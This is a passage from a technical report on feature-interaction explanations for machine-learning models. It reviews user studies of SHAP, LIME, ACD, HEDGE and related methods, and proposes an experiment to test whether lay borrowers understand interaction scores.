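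Joint effects can also cancel out in the third step, because it checks only whether the groups add up to the final output. If one pair adds 4 and another subtracts 4, listing all four features separately gives the right total with no penalty, so iShap would list them separately even though both pairs passed the test. The test can also miss a pair whose interaction is positive in some coalitions and negative in others. The authors acknowledge this risk but report that the test improved the results overall by excluding false interactions.

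### Models built from single and pair terms

A lender can avoid much of this by using a model that people can inspect directly. An explainable boosting machine has the form

log-odds = c + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each f is a function that the training algorithm builds from many small decision trees. The second sum usually covers only a selection of pairs. A graph can show each single-feature function, and a coloured grid can show each pair function. These terms are the model itself, so adding them up gives its exact output, with no proxy and no estimation error.

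The graphs also provide information that a single score cannot. A curve for utilization shows how its term changes as utilization falls from 60 to 50 per cent. According to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, SHAP scores cannot capture small changes of this kind. If utilization also appears in pairwise terms, the applicant needs the relevant rows of those grids as well.

But the split between single and joint effects is still not unique. The designer can add any function of utilization to a pair term that includes it, and subtract the same function from utilization's single term, without changing the output for anyone. A convention has to fix the split, and a common one requires each pair term to average zero over either of its features, which moves as much as possible into the single terms. That average depends on a reference distribution, so the split has the same baseline problem.

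The loan model's penalty of 4 for a short history with high utilization shows the effect. For an applicant with both factors, three conventions give different terms:

| Convention | Constant | Short history | High utilization | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms are zero when either factor is absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Terms average zero, with each factor present in half of customers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
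| Terms average zero, with a short history in 40 per cent and high utilization in 30 per cent | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.68 |

The averages in the last two rows treat the factors as independent. All three rows add up to 4 and describe the same model. An applicant who saw only one row could conclude that the penalty is entirely joint or that less than half of it is joint.

The effect of a particular change does not depend on the convention. If the applicant corrects the short history, the history term and the pair term together fall by 4 in every row (by 1.2 and 2.8 in the last row, for example). A lender with such a model can therefore calculate the exact effect of a correction from two terms, whatever convention its software uses.

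A model restricted to pairs cannot represent the four-factor rule, and converting its log-odds to probabilities still creates interactions that do not appear in its terms. The restriction may make the lender's predictions worse, depending on the data. The lender can check by training an unrestricted model on the same applications and comparing the two on new ones.

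## Studies in which people were shown interaction explanations

Xu and colleagues calculated what a perfectly careful reader could predict from an explanation. Very few researchers have shown interaction explanations to real readers, and most of those who did used film reviews and neural networks that are now several generations old. Their results are early evidence about how people respond to these explanations and may not apply to current language models.

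The scores people saw in these text studies also differ from the pair scores in the loan example because each one combines the single and joint effects of a whole group of words, such as "not bad". Like Archipelago's scores, these group scores have easily read signs but cannot show whether correcting one of two factors would be enough.

### Which explanation people preferred

The earliest of these studies tested Mahé, a method that adds interactions to a LIME explanation. Mahé hides random words in a sentence, records the model's outputs, and fits LIME's single-word scores to them. It then trains a small neural network on the same outputs and uses the network's weights to find words that interact. Finally, it adds terms for those interactions to account for what the single-word scores miss.

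In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) asked 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to choose between Mahé's explanations and LIME's. The model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative using an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text word by word. For the sentence "The movie makes absolutely no sense", LIME scored each word separately, while Mahé gave "absolutely" and "no" a joint score. The two displays otherwise looked much the same. Five workers judged each of 40 sentences, and the majority preferred Mahé's interaction explanation for 26 of them (65 per cent, p = 0.029).

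This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 65 per cent is the share of sentences for which a majority of five workers chose the interaction explanation, and each worker would need to choose it only about 58 per cent of the time to produce that figure. The p-value matches an approximate one-sided test. An exact test on the same counts gives 0.04 (one-sided) or 0.08 (two-sided).

The choice of sentences also favoured Mahé. Tsang and colleagues detected interactions in more than 95 per cent of sentences, but they used only those in which the interaction's sign differed from LIME's scores for the same words, which is where an additive explanation is most likely to look wrong. They also used only sentences that the model had classified correctly, because explanations of a faulty model can confuse workers. As a result, workers could choose the display that matched their own reading of the sentence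 without thinking about the model.

That restriction excluded some of the cases where an explanation would be most useful. The same LSTM treated the combinations of "too" with "bad" and "only" with "worse" as positive. Someone checking the model would want to know this, but a crowd worker might well reject an explanation that showed it.

Mahé's explanations did fit the model better. Adding one interaction reduced the average squared error on altered sentences from 0.101 to 0.056. But the workers could not see this, so their votes do not confirm it.

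### Trust and the choice between two models

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) builds phrases from single words. It relies on an earlier method, contextual decomposition, which splits the output of each layer of a network into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part that comes from everything else. The phrase's part at the final layer is its score. ACD starts with the highest-scoring words, tries adding a neighbouring word to each, and ranks the longer phrases by how much the score changes. For "not very good", the reader would see a strongly positive score for "very good" and a negative score for the full phrase.

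*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) tested ACD on 11 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning class. The students compared it with three non-hierarchical methods: CD, integrated gradients and occlusion, which hides part of the input and records how far the output falls. The models classified film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs.

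In one task, the students had to identify the more accurate of two models. The weaker model was a copy of the stronger one with some of its weights shuffled. Each question showed explanations of both models' predictions on two examples. Each model was right about a different one, so the students could not just pick the model with the correct answer. Each student made 36 comparisons, three for each combination of method and dataset.

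In the other task, the students saw four explanations of the same prediction and ranked them by how much each made them trust the model.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the two models | Choosing the better model | ACD's trust ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85.8% and 79.8% | Only ACD and CD beat guessing | Significantly above all three rivals |
| Handwritten digits | 97.7% and 79.6% | ACD performed much like the others | Significantly above occlusion only |
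| Photographs | 42.8% and 32.3% | Only ACD beat guessing | Significantly above all three rivals |

Singh and colleagues present the students' scores in a chart and state in the text which differences were significant. On film reviews, ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not CD. On photographs, its advantage over the other methods was only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. Each result is based on 33 answers, three from each student. Even if all 33 were independent, students would have needed to get 22 right with a method to beat guessing at the 5 per cent level.

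The comparison between ACD and CD is the most informative, because both use the same scoring rule and ACD adds groups of words. On film reviews, the groups did not significantly improve the students' choice of model, but the students ranked ACD significantly higher for trust. A sample this small could easily miss a modest improvement. Even so, the study gives better evidence that the groups increase trust than that they improve judgement.

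Choosing between models is also a developer's task, whereas a refused borrower needs to understand one decision by one model. A student might choose correctly by noticing that the damaged model's explanations look messier, without understanding how either model reached any particular decision.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) repeated the trust ranking with two new methods, SOC and SCD, in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. They had noticed that a phrase's score under CD or ACD can depend on the words around it, which makes it hard to say what the phrase contributes by itself. Both new methods use a language model to replace the surrounding words with plausible alternatives, then average the phrase's effect over these replacements. SOC measures the effect by hiding the phrase, while SCD works through the network's layers as CD does.

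For film reviews, the model was BERT, an early transformer language model. People ranked SOC significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and above GradSHAP, an additive method (p < 0.001). Of the trust studies, this one comes closest to directly comparing additive and interaction explanations, because all the displays arranged the phrases in the same kind of tree. Jin and colleagues do not state how many people took part.

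People may have trusted SOC more than GradSHAP because its scores matched their own reading of the phrases, not because it captures interactions. SOC's phrase scores agreed best with human ratings of the same phrases, with a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for GradSHAP and 0.37 for ACD. ACD can also give a phrase a score that differs from the sum of its words' scores, yet it ranked below SOC.

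A second ranking used an LSTM that identifies relationships stated in a sentence, such as whether two people are siblings. SCD ranked first, significantly above both CD and Direct Feed (p < 10⁻⁶). Direct Feed gives the model a phrase by itself and uses the output as the score. None of the methods in this ranking was additive.

### Guessing the model's verdict

HEDGE works in the opposite direction to ACD. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where neighbouring parts interact most weakly, as measured by an approximation of the Shapley interaction index. It then scores each phrase by how strongly the model favours its original prediction when given only that phrase.

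Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, gave nine Mechanical Turk annotators 100 film reviews, along with the word or phrase that each of several methods scored highest. The annotators guessed from each word or phrase whether the model, an LSTM in this comparison, had called the review positive or negative, or said they could not tell. For "Not a bad movie at all!", the phrase "bad movie" suggests a negative prediction, while "not a bad" suggests a positive one. The annotators saw no interaction scores. The coherence score is the share of guesses that matched the model's prediction.

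| Method | Coherence score |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| SampleShapley | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | 0.75 |
| C-Shapley | 0.73 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

HEDGE came first, but LIME, which scores single words, was only 0.04 behind. With 100 reviews, a gap this small could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues report no significance test. HEDGE's phrases could also be up to five words long, so its annotators probably saw more words than LIME's did. ACD can also select phrases, but it came second to last. The results therefore do not show that including interactions generally helps people guess a verdict.

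The study also had no comparison group without explanations. Annotators saw the review itself, and the LSTM classified 87 per cent of the reviews correctly. An annotator who ignored the phrase and judged every review correctly would therefore have matched the model 87 per cent of the time, almost as often as the annotators did with HEDGE.

The results for BERT are more discouraging. It classified 97 per cent of the reviews correctly, but guesses based on HEDGE's phrases matched its classifications only 75 per cent of the time. A good reader could have matched them more often without any explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Five words may also have been too few to represent BERT's reasons. In a separate test, scattering the words of the top phrase through the rest of the text reduced BERT's confidence much more than that of the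 two older models, which suggests that BERT relied more on context.

### Lay participants and expert tools

The text studies recruited students and crowd workers for low-stakes tasks. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the people who might receive these explanations in practice. It involved 32 lay participants and four tasks in which AI supports a critical decision, covering health, safety, finance and education. In interviews, the participants selected, sorted and discussed cards showing twelve forms of explanation, including feature interaction. Their choices became rough designs for an explanation.

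*EUCA* first reviewed existing techniques and kept the forms of explanation that the team judged people could understand without technical knowledge. The sessions then explored each form's strengths and weaknesses and the goals it might serve, including detecting bias and improving a predicted outcome. The study is therefore useful for learning what people want from an explanation. However, selecting a card is a different task from using its contents to predict a model's response, and the format does not directly compare accuracy with and without interactions.

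Later work on tables of data has addressed experts. *FINCH* avoids interaction scores and draws curves instead. Its running example is a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals:

1. The user chooses a feature, such as the hour of the day, and sees the average prediction for each hour, with peaks at rush hour.
2. The user adds a second feature, such as the day of the week. If the prediction under examination is for a weekend, a new curve shows the average for weekends only. The rush-hour peaks disappear, and an afternoon peak takes their place.
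3. The user adds further features, such as winter, and the display highlights how the curve changes each time.

An optional view separates each change into the new feature's own effect and its interaction with the earlier features. Because every curve is an average over real cases, the method never needs a prediction for a case that combines July with winter. But the curves reflect correlations in the data, as conditional replacement does. If winter weekends in the data had unusually bad weather, the curve would include the effect of the weather.

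*FINCH* reports a user study with machine-learning experts as evidence that the tool is helpful and usable. It also cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that domain experts prefer to see interactions, such as the one between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. A borrower may lack both a doctor's knowledge of how such features relate and a machine-learning expert's ability to read this type of curve, so neither finding shows that a lay reader would understand the display.

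### Preference, trust and understanding

People can prefer an explanation because it agrees with what they already think. Mahé's evaluation was especially open to this because it used only sentences that the model had classified correctly. Singh and colleagues also limited their trust rankings to correct predictions, all from the more accurate model. They also had a damaged model but did not ask how much the students trusted it after seeing its explanations. If ACD had made both models seem trustworthy, its high ranking would have been a sign that it can raise trust in a model that doesn't deserve it.

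A ranking also does not measure the absolute level of understanding. ACD's average trust score on photographs was 3.5 out of 4, so students usually placed it first or second among the four displays, but they could have done this without understanding any of the displays.

An experiment by Jin, Wei and colleagues shows that an explanation can look sensible while missing unusual behaviour in a model. They trained an LSTM to reverse its classification of isolated words but to classify full sentences as accurately as before. Direct Feed exposed the reversal, and the correlation between its scores and the weights of a simple reference model fell to −0.38. The correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60. Jin, Wei and colleagues count this in favour of SOC and SCD, which are their own methods. That is reasonable if nobody will ever give the model a single word, but anyone who chose the explanations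 that looked most sensible would have missed the reversal.

People's reports of their own understanding are not much better evidence. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that explanations improve subjective understanding but that their effect on trust is unclear. People can accept an accurate explanation of a model and still be unable to predict what the model will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested ordinary heatmaps without interaction scores and found that only some participants predicted the model well, even when the explanations were fully correct.

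### The comparison that is missing

The most direct way to measure how well people understand a model is to ask them what it will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model would output for a changed input.

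A limited search of preprints, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no controlled experiment that compared additive and interaction explanations on either test. The search did not cover medical or psychological databases, which may contain such an experiment. HEDGE's evaluation was a form of forward simulation, but it compared top-ranked phrases and did not show people any interaction scores.

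Two recent studies come close to testing interaction explanations on people. *CoAX* (2026) compared attribution scores, importance scores and no explanation in a forward simulation task. On a dataset about forest cover, the most accurate participants were those who saw attribution scores and added them up. This shows a weakness in using forward simulation to test whether people understand how features work together. Anyone who knows the baseline output can get the answer by adding an efficient explanation's scores to it, without that understanding.

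*Rules or Weights?* (2026) measured both forward and counterfactual simulation for different types of explanation. On a dataset about mushrooms, participants who worked through attributes and thresholds predicted the output with 74.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.4 per cent for those who reasoned from feature attributions. Rules may be a serious alternative to interaction scores because they can state a joint condition directly, such as "refuse if the history is short and utilization is high". But these figures compare ways of reasoning, which participants may have chosen, and do not show how they would have done with scores for pairs of features.

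### An experiment that would test understanding

A good experiment would use counterfactual simulation and cases in which the interaction decides the outcome. The two loan rules from the start of the report provide such cases. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose penalty is 3 points or more, and an applicant with a short history and high utilization has a penalty of 4. Researchers would ask participants whether the lender would approve this applicant if only the short history were corrected.

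The correct answer is yes if the penalty needs both factors and no if either factor triggers it. The additive explanation is the same in both cases. The interaction explanation differs, but it helps participants only if they know how to combine the scores:

| How the participant calculates the remaining penalty | Penalty needs both factors | Either factor triggers the penalty | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
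| Subtracts the history's Shapley value | 4 − 2 = 2, approve | 4 − 2 = 2, approve | 1 of 2 |
| Subtracts the history's single score and ignores the pair | 4 − 0 = 4, refuse | 4 − 4 = 0, approve | 0 of 2 |
| Subtracts the history's single score and the pair score | 4 − 0 − 4 = 0, approve | 4 − 4 − (−4) = 4, refuse | 2 of 2 |

With interaction scores, participants could therefore go from answering half of these questions correctly to answering all of them correctly, or none. Nobody can tell from preference or trust ratings which would happen, because a participant in the second row may feel as well informed as one in the third.

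The researchers would recruit people without technical training and randomly assign them to four groups:

1. one that sees the application and the decision, with no explanation
2. one that also sees the Shapley values
3. one that also sees an order-2 explanation, with single and pair scores
4. one that also reads a plain sentence about each possible correction, such as "correcting your credit history alone would remove 4 points"

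Everyone would see the same applications and decisions from the same models. The second and third groups would have the same baseline, colours and instructions, and both sets of scores would sum to the same total. The sentence shown to the fourth group would contain much of the answer, but a lender could give real applicants the same sentence. Separate groups are better than showing each person every display, because someone who has seen the pair scores may keep looking for interactions afterwards.

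Some questions should involve factors that do not interact, such as the delinquency in the original loan model. Both types of explanation give delinquency the same score, so if the interaction group did worse on these questions, the extra numbers probably confused them. Other questions should use a model that is wrong because of an interaction, like the LSTM that treated "too bad" as praise. Participants would decide whether to accept each of the model's predictions, and the researchers would check whether the explanations helped them reject the wrong ones.

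The main outcome would be the share of correct predictions, reported separately for each type of question. Confidence and trust would also be worth recording, because a display that raised confidence but not accuracy could do harm. The sample would have to be much larger than in the early studies. To detect an increase from 50 to 60 per cent correct with the usual 80 per cent probability, the researchers would need about 390 independent answers in each group. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so asking 11 students many questions each would not replace recruiting more people.

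Even if the interaction group beat the Shapley group, lenders would still need to know whether it did better than the plain-sentence group.

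## Studies of how people read and use feature attributions

Researchers have tested ordinary explanations on far more people than interaction explanations. More than 1,200 people took part in the five studies below. Most saw single-feature scores and none saw an interaction score, so the results are only indirect evidence about interaction scores. If people struggle to add up single-feature scores, they would probably struggle more with interaction explanations, which have more numbers to add. But if they make mistakes because single-feature scores leave out joint effects, that counts in favour of interaction scores.

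### The illusion of understanding

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP values produce an illusion of explanatory depth in people without technical training. Psychologists use this term for people's tendency to think they know how something, such as a bicycle, works until someone asks them to explain it.

The participants played private lenders on an invented lending site, where a random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked values that lowered it. They could also load other requests or enter an invented one and see the model's prediction. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. At each stage they rated their understanding of the model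 from 1 to 7:

| Stage | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Sixty-three per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the crowd workers gave a lower rating after seeing their test results than after exploring the SHAP values. The crowd workers ended up less confident than before they saw any explanation. On average, the moderated group answered only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the crowd workers 2.66, when guessing would have given 1.86.

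The moderated group's earlier drop in ratings is better evidence of an illusion than the drop after the test, because anyone might lower their rating after learning that they got most of a test wrong. The earlier drop came after they had only tried to write down how the model worked, before seeing any test results. The crowd workers, who spent less time writing, showed no clear drop at that stage. The test was also demanding, because it asked how the model behaves in general, whereas each SHAP value explains one prediction.

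The colours in the spreadsheet could reveal interactions. In an additive model with marginal replacement, a feature value gets the same score in every row, so a value whose colour changes from row to row must interact with something. Six participants thought aloud as they worked. All six realised that interactions were present, but they often over- or underestimated them. For example, a participant might conclude that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and miss that gender also had an effect. Some participants asked for examples to illustrate interactions.

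This supports the case for interaction scores, because people looked for joint effects without being told to and misjudged their sizes, which a pair score gives directly. But the falling ratings are a reason to be careful about using self-ratings to test such scores. Chromik and colleagues defined a 7, the top of their scale, as understanding the feature values and their possible interactions. A display that lists interactions could easily lead people to rate themselves a 7 before they understand any of them.

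### Reading more than an explanation contains

People also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this with 200 adults in the United Kingdom. The participants read about a model that predicts whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease, and each saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
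- a decision surface, which maps how the prediction for one person changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual, which states the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For instance, the bar chart shows which features matter overall, but not whether a higher body-mass index would raise the predicted risk.

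| Explanation | Correct when the explanation gave the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression model. Guessing among three answers would be correct 33 per cent of the time, so with three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at recognising that the answer was missing. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly gave an answer were more confident than those who recognised that they could not answer.

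Xuan and colleagues used only logistic regression and decision trees, whose workings anyone can inspect. The explanations were therefore accurate, and the errors came from how people read them. More faithful explanations would not have prevented these errors, and the same is likely true of interaction scores.

The decision surface is the closest any of these studies came to an interaction display. It shows how two features jointly determine the output, much like the pair grids of an explainable boosting machine. One question was whether raising a person's glucose to a given level would change the prediction if their body-mass index stayed the same. The 85 per cent success rate suggests that lay readers can follow a joint effect shown as a map. It does not show that maps are better than bars, because each explanation had different questions.

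The same map also misled people. It showed two of the seven features but not whether they were the most influential, and most participants did not recognise this limitation. A display that highlights one interacting pair could mislead people in the same way.

### Three charts of the same scores

An order-2 interaction explanation requires people to combine scores. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can combine single-feature scores and whether a different chart helps.

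Researchers compared three charts of SHAP values for a predicted house price. A bar chart draws every value from the same zero line. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction for this house, so people can see that the values add up. A force plot places the positive values on one side of the prediction and the negative values on the other, as if they were pushing against each other.

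The first experiment had 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of the charts and answered nine questions about each. The fitted statistical model implies these success rates for a typical participant:

| Chart | Which features matter most | Whether a feature raises or lowers the price | Combined effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
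| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

The waterfall plot was no better than the bar chart overall, even on the questions about combined effects that it should have made easier. It had a small advantage on some questions when people saw it after another chart. The force plot was worse, mainly when people saw it first. Collaris and colleagues then redesigned the waterfall and force plots and tested them on another 279 people, but the new versions were not notably better. Experience with charts and knowledge of AI made little difference.

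The scores for combined effects may be somewhat too low. One question asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a given value, and many participants seem to have missed the word "smallest". Without that requirement, 52 per cent would have answered it correctly, but about half would still have failed a task that only required adding up a few numbers on a chart.

These results count against showing raw interaction scores. To predict the effect of one correction, a reader may have to add a single-feature score to several pair scores, some of them negative, which is harder than any task in the experiment.

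But even a reader who adds SHAP values perfectly can be wrong about the model. In the original loan example, the short history has a Shapley value of 2 and the delinquency has 3, so a reader asked about their combined effect would add them and answer 5. Correcting both would in fact remove 7 points, because it would also cancel the effect of high utilization. The interaction explanation gives the right figure by assigning 0 to the history, 3 to the delinquency and 4 to the combination of short history and high utilization. Collaris and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether people understood the explanation as a proxy for whether they understood the model. Interaction scores could narrow the gap between the two, but only for people who can add them correctly.

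Another question asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. None of the charts contained the answer, because Shapley values cannot show this, yet 91 per cent of participants predicted a rise or a fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense about the housing market, such as the idea that more crime must lower house prices, rather than on information about the model.

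### Correcting a misreading

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found in *Explanation Navigator* that giving people the missing information may not be enough to correct these errors.

The study began with interviews of nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had given an applicant, Alex, a score of 31 on his request for a higher card limit. The participants saw three explanations one at a time: a bar chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. For each, they had to say which features mattered most, whether a particular value had helped or hurt, whether raising that value would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the three explanations gives enough information to answer all four questions.

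The participants usually understood what an explanation showed. If it did not contain the answer, they rarely said so and made an assumption instead:

- With the SHAP chart, four of the nine used the size and sign of a feature's score to decide how changing the feature would affect the result. One reasoned that features with negative scores must have low values and should go up.
- With the counterfactual, seven assumed that the features to change were the most important ones.
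- With the curves, all nine treated a curve's shape or steepness as a measure of importance. All nine also assumed that the curves would look the same for other applicants.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". An explanation leaves out how it was produced, which causes harm only when a reader asks a question that depends on those details.

The participants then saw all three explanations together, which between them answered every question, but most kept relying on the one they liked best. One had wrongly inferred feature importance from the curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that the method was sound. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct people either, because it never told them what was wrong with their original reasoning. These findings come from nine interviews and were not quantified,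 so they are suggestive at best.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that also addresses the mistake. The Explanation Navigator:

1. works out what the user wants to know
2. checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it
3. if not, states the relevant limit and the reason for it
4. shows another explanation that does answer the question

A language model interprets the question and words the reply. The researchers wrote the description of each explanation's limits, and ordinary software calculates the scores, so the language model does not have to invent either.

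In an online test of the system, 316 people saw either SHAP values or the curves. For each type of explanation, one group also saw a short note about its meaning, a second used a chatbot that stated limits but offered no further explanation, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions, without the chatbot, about two new applicants. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

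| Questions | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and another explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answer available | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, answer not available | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, answer not available | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On the questions without an available answer, stating the limits raised accuracy by 21 percentage points for SHAP and 18 for the curves. The full Navigator raised it by 37 points for SHAP and 44 for the curves, and its advantage over stating the limits alone was also statistically significant. The paper's overall accuracy figures for the SHAP groups do not quite match its figures for the two kinds of question, but the overall gain from the Navigator is about 27 points either way.

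The chatbot probably did more than teach people to answer "cannot tell", because their accuracy on the other questions rose by about 13 points for both types of explanation rather than falling. Some of the gain could come from extra time and attention, since the Navigator groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the explanation-only groups about 10. The online study also had no group whose chatbot only supplied further explanations, so it does not test the finding from the interviews that this approach fails. Even after using the Navigator, people read too much into the explanation on more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer.

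People who saw SHAP values and learned only about their limits from a chatbot understood the explanation better than people who saw the values without the chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. A lender that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the information about limits that prevents mistakes.

The study suggests both a use for interaction scores and a problem with them. The Navigator could show a pair score as the further explanation when a borrower asks whether correcting one factor would be enough. But a pair score is leaky, because its meaning depends on the baseline, the index and the output scale, none of which can be seen from the number. A lender that only added pair scores to a SHAP chart would repeat the approach that failed in the interviews.

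### Decisions, confidence and automation bias

Understanding an explanation matters to an analyst only if it leads to better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether explanations do this with 37 participants, who made 3,735 case reviews. Five were professional fraud analysts, many of the others had technical knowledge, and 25 of the 37 had used Shapley explanations before, so they were not typical lay readers.

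Five of the paper's seven authors work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The study could therefore use real card payments, but outsiders cannot obtain that dataset. The main result does not obviously serve the company's interests, since it gives customers little reason to pay for explanations. The authors have released the records of all the reviews.

The cases came from the payment data and four public datasets on credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the person's data. Most reviews also included short written reasons and a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, while some had no explanation, as a control. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The eight Shapley variants differed only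 in what replaced the absent features.

The results are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation, and for clarity, 1 means equal to the average of all the explanations. The ± figures are standard errors. The last column shows how often the displayed scores and a slower, more accurate calculation ranked the same feature first.

| Replacement for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Same top feature |
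|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 90% |
| Mean | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 | 83% |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.09 | 86% |
| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 80% |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 63% |
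| Counterfactual | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 53% |
| Cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 90% |

No variant clearly improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The highest estimate, 1.19, has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation (an invented figure), that interval would correspond to their being right 77 to 87 per cent of the time with one. For ordinary marginal replacement, the same calculation gives 68 to 81 per cent. A gain of several points, which would matter a great deal to a bank, could therefore have gone undetected, as could a loss.

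Explanations did not save time either. With the zero baseline, the typical decision took 16 per cent longer than with no explanation.

The effect on confidence was clearer, but less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The mean baseline, conditional replacement and counterfactual variants raised confidence substantially. If half the decisions made without an explanation had "strong" confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61 per cent. Four other variants had estimated odds ratios above 1 that could easily be due to chance, and the result for the last variant was borderline.

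The paper concludes that explanations create a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This worry is reasonable, but it is based on the gap between confidence and accuracy. Greater confidence is harmful only if people were not already too cautious, and a three-word confidence scale cannot show whether they were. A direct test would count how often people accept the model's wrong answers with and without an explanation. The released records include the model's predictions and the participants' decisions, so this test is possible.

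The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the scores within milliseconds. As the last column of the table shows, the estimates for the conditional and counterfactual variants often put the wrong feature first, yet these two variants raised confidence most. Participants found the three variants with the most accurate top feature least clear. With only eight variants, these patterns could be a coincidence, but they don't support the idea that people can sense when an explanation is accurate.

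It also complicates the paper's claim that the differences come only from how the variants are defined. Some may come from estimation error, which tends to be larger for pair scores than for single-feature scores.

Standard computational measures did not predict people's reactions. Participants found the variant based on cases with chosen outputs one of the most confusing, even though it did best on the insertion test and its scores were the most concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume makes an explanation easier to read. Across individual cases, none of the measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. The study did not test whether they predicted usefulness. The good insertion and deletion results that Thies and colleagues reported for their pair scores therefore give no reason to expect a clearer explanation.

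Whether interaction scores would improve accuracy depends on why the explanations failed to help. If single-feature scores hid joint effects an analyst needed to see, interaction scores might do better. But half of the models were logistic regressions, which have no interactions in log-odds. The published estimates combine these models with the boosted trees, so they cannot show whether explanations helped less when interactions mattered. The confidence results apply more directly to interaction scores, because a more elaborate display could reassure people in the same way without helping them decide.

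### Evidence that attributions help

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues on a university admissions algorithm had more favourable results. Interactive explanations and explanations that revealed the algorithm's workings both improved people's objective understanding, as summarised in a 2024 study by Xuan and colleagues. This is evidence that lay people can learn how a model behaves, but much of the benefit may come from changing an input and seeing the result, which a list of scores does not let them do.

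The same summary describes work by Bove and colleagues, who found that people felt they understood single-feature scores better when the scores came with context. Showing people several counterfactual examples also improved their objective understanding. Both results suggest that presentation matters, although the first concerns people's own impressions.

The less favourable studies also had some positive results. The lenders in the experiment by Chromik and colleagues predicted the model's outputs better than chance. However, they had also seen many predictions and could try out their own cases, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the SHAP values contributed. Collaris and colleagues found that people nearly always identified the most important features on a bar chart, and that people who rated a chart as more informative tended to answer more questions correctly,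 so self-reports have some value.

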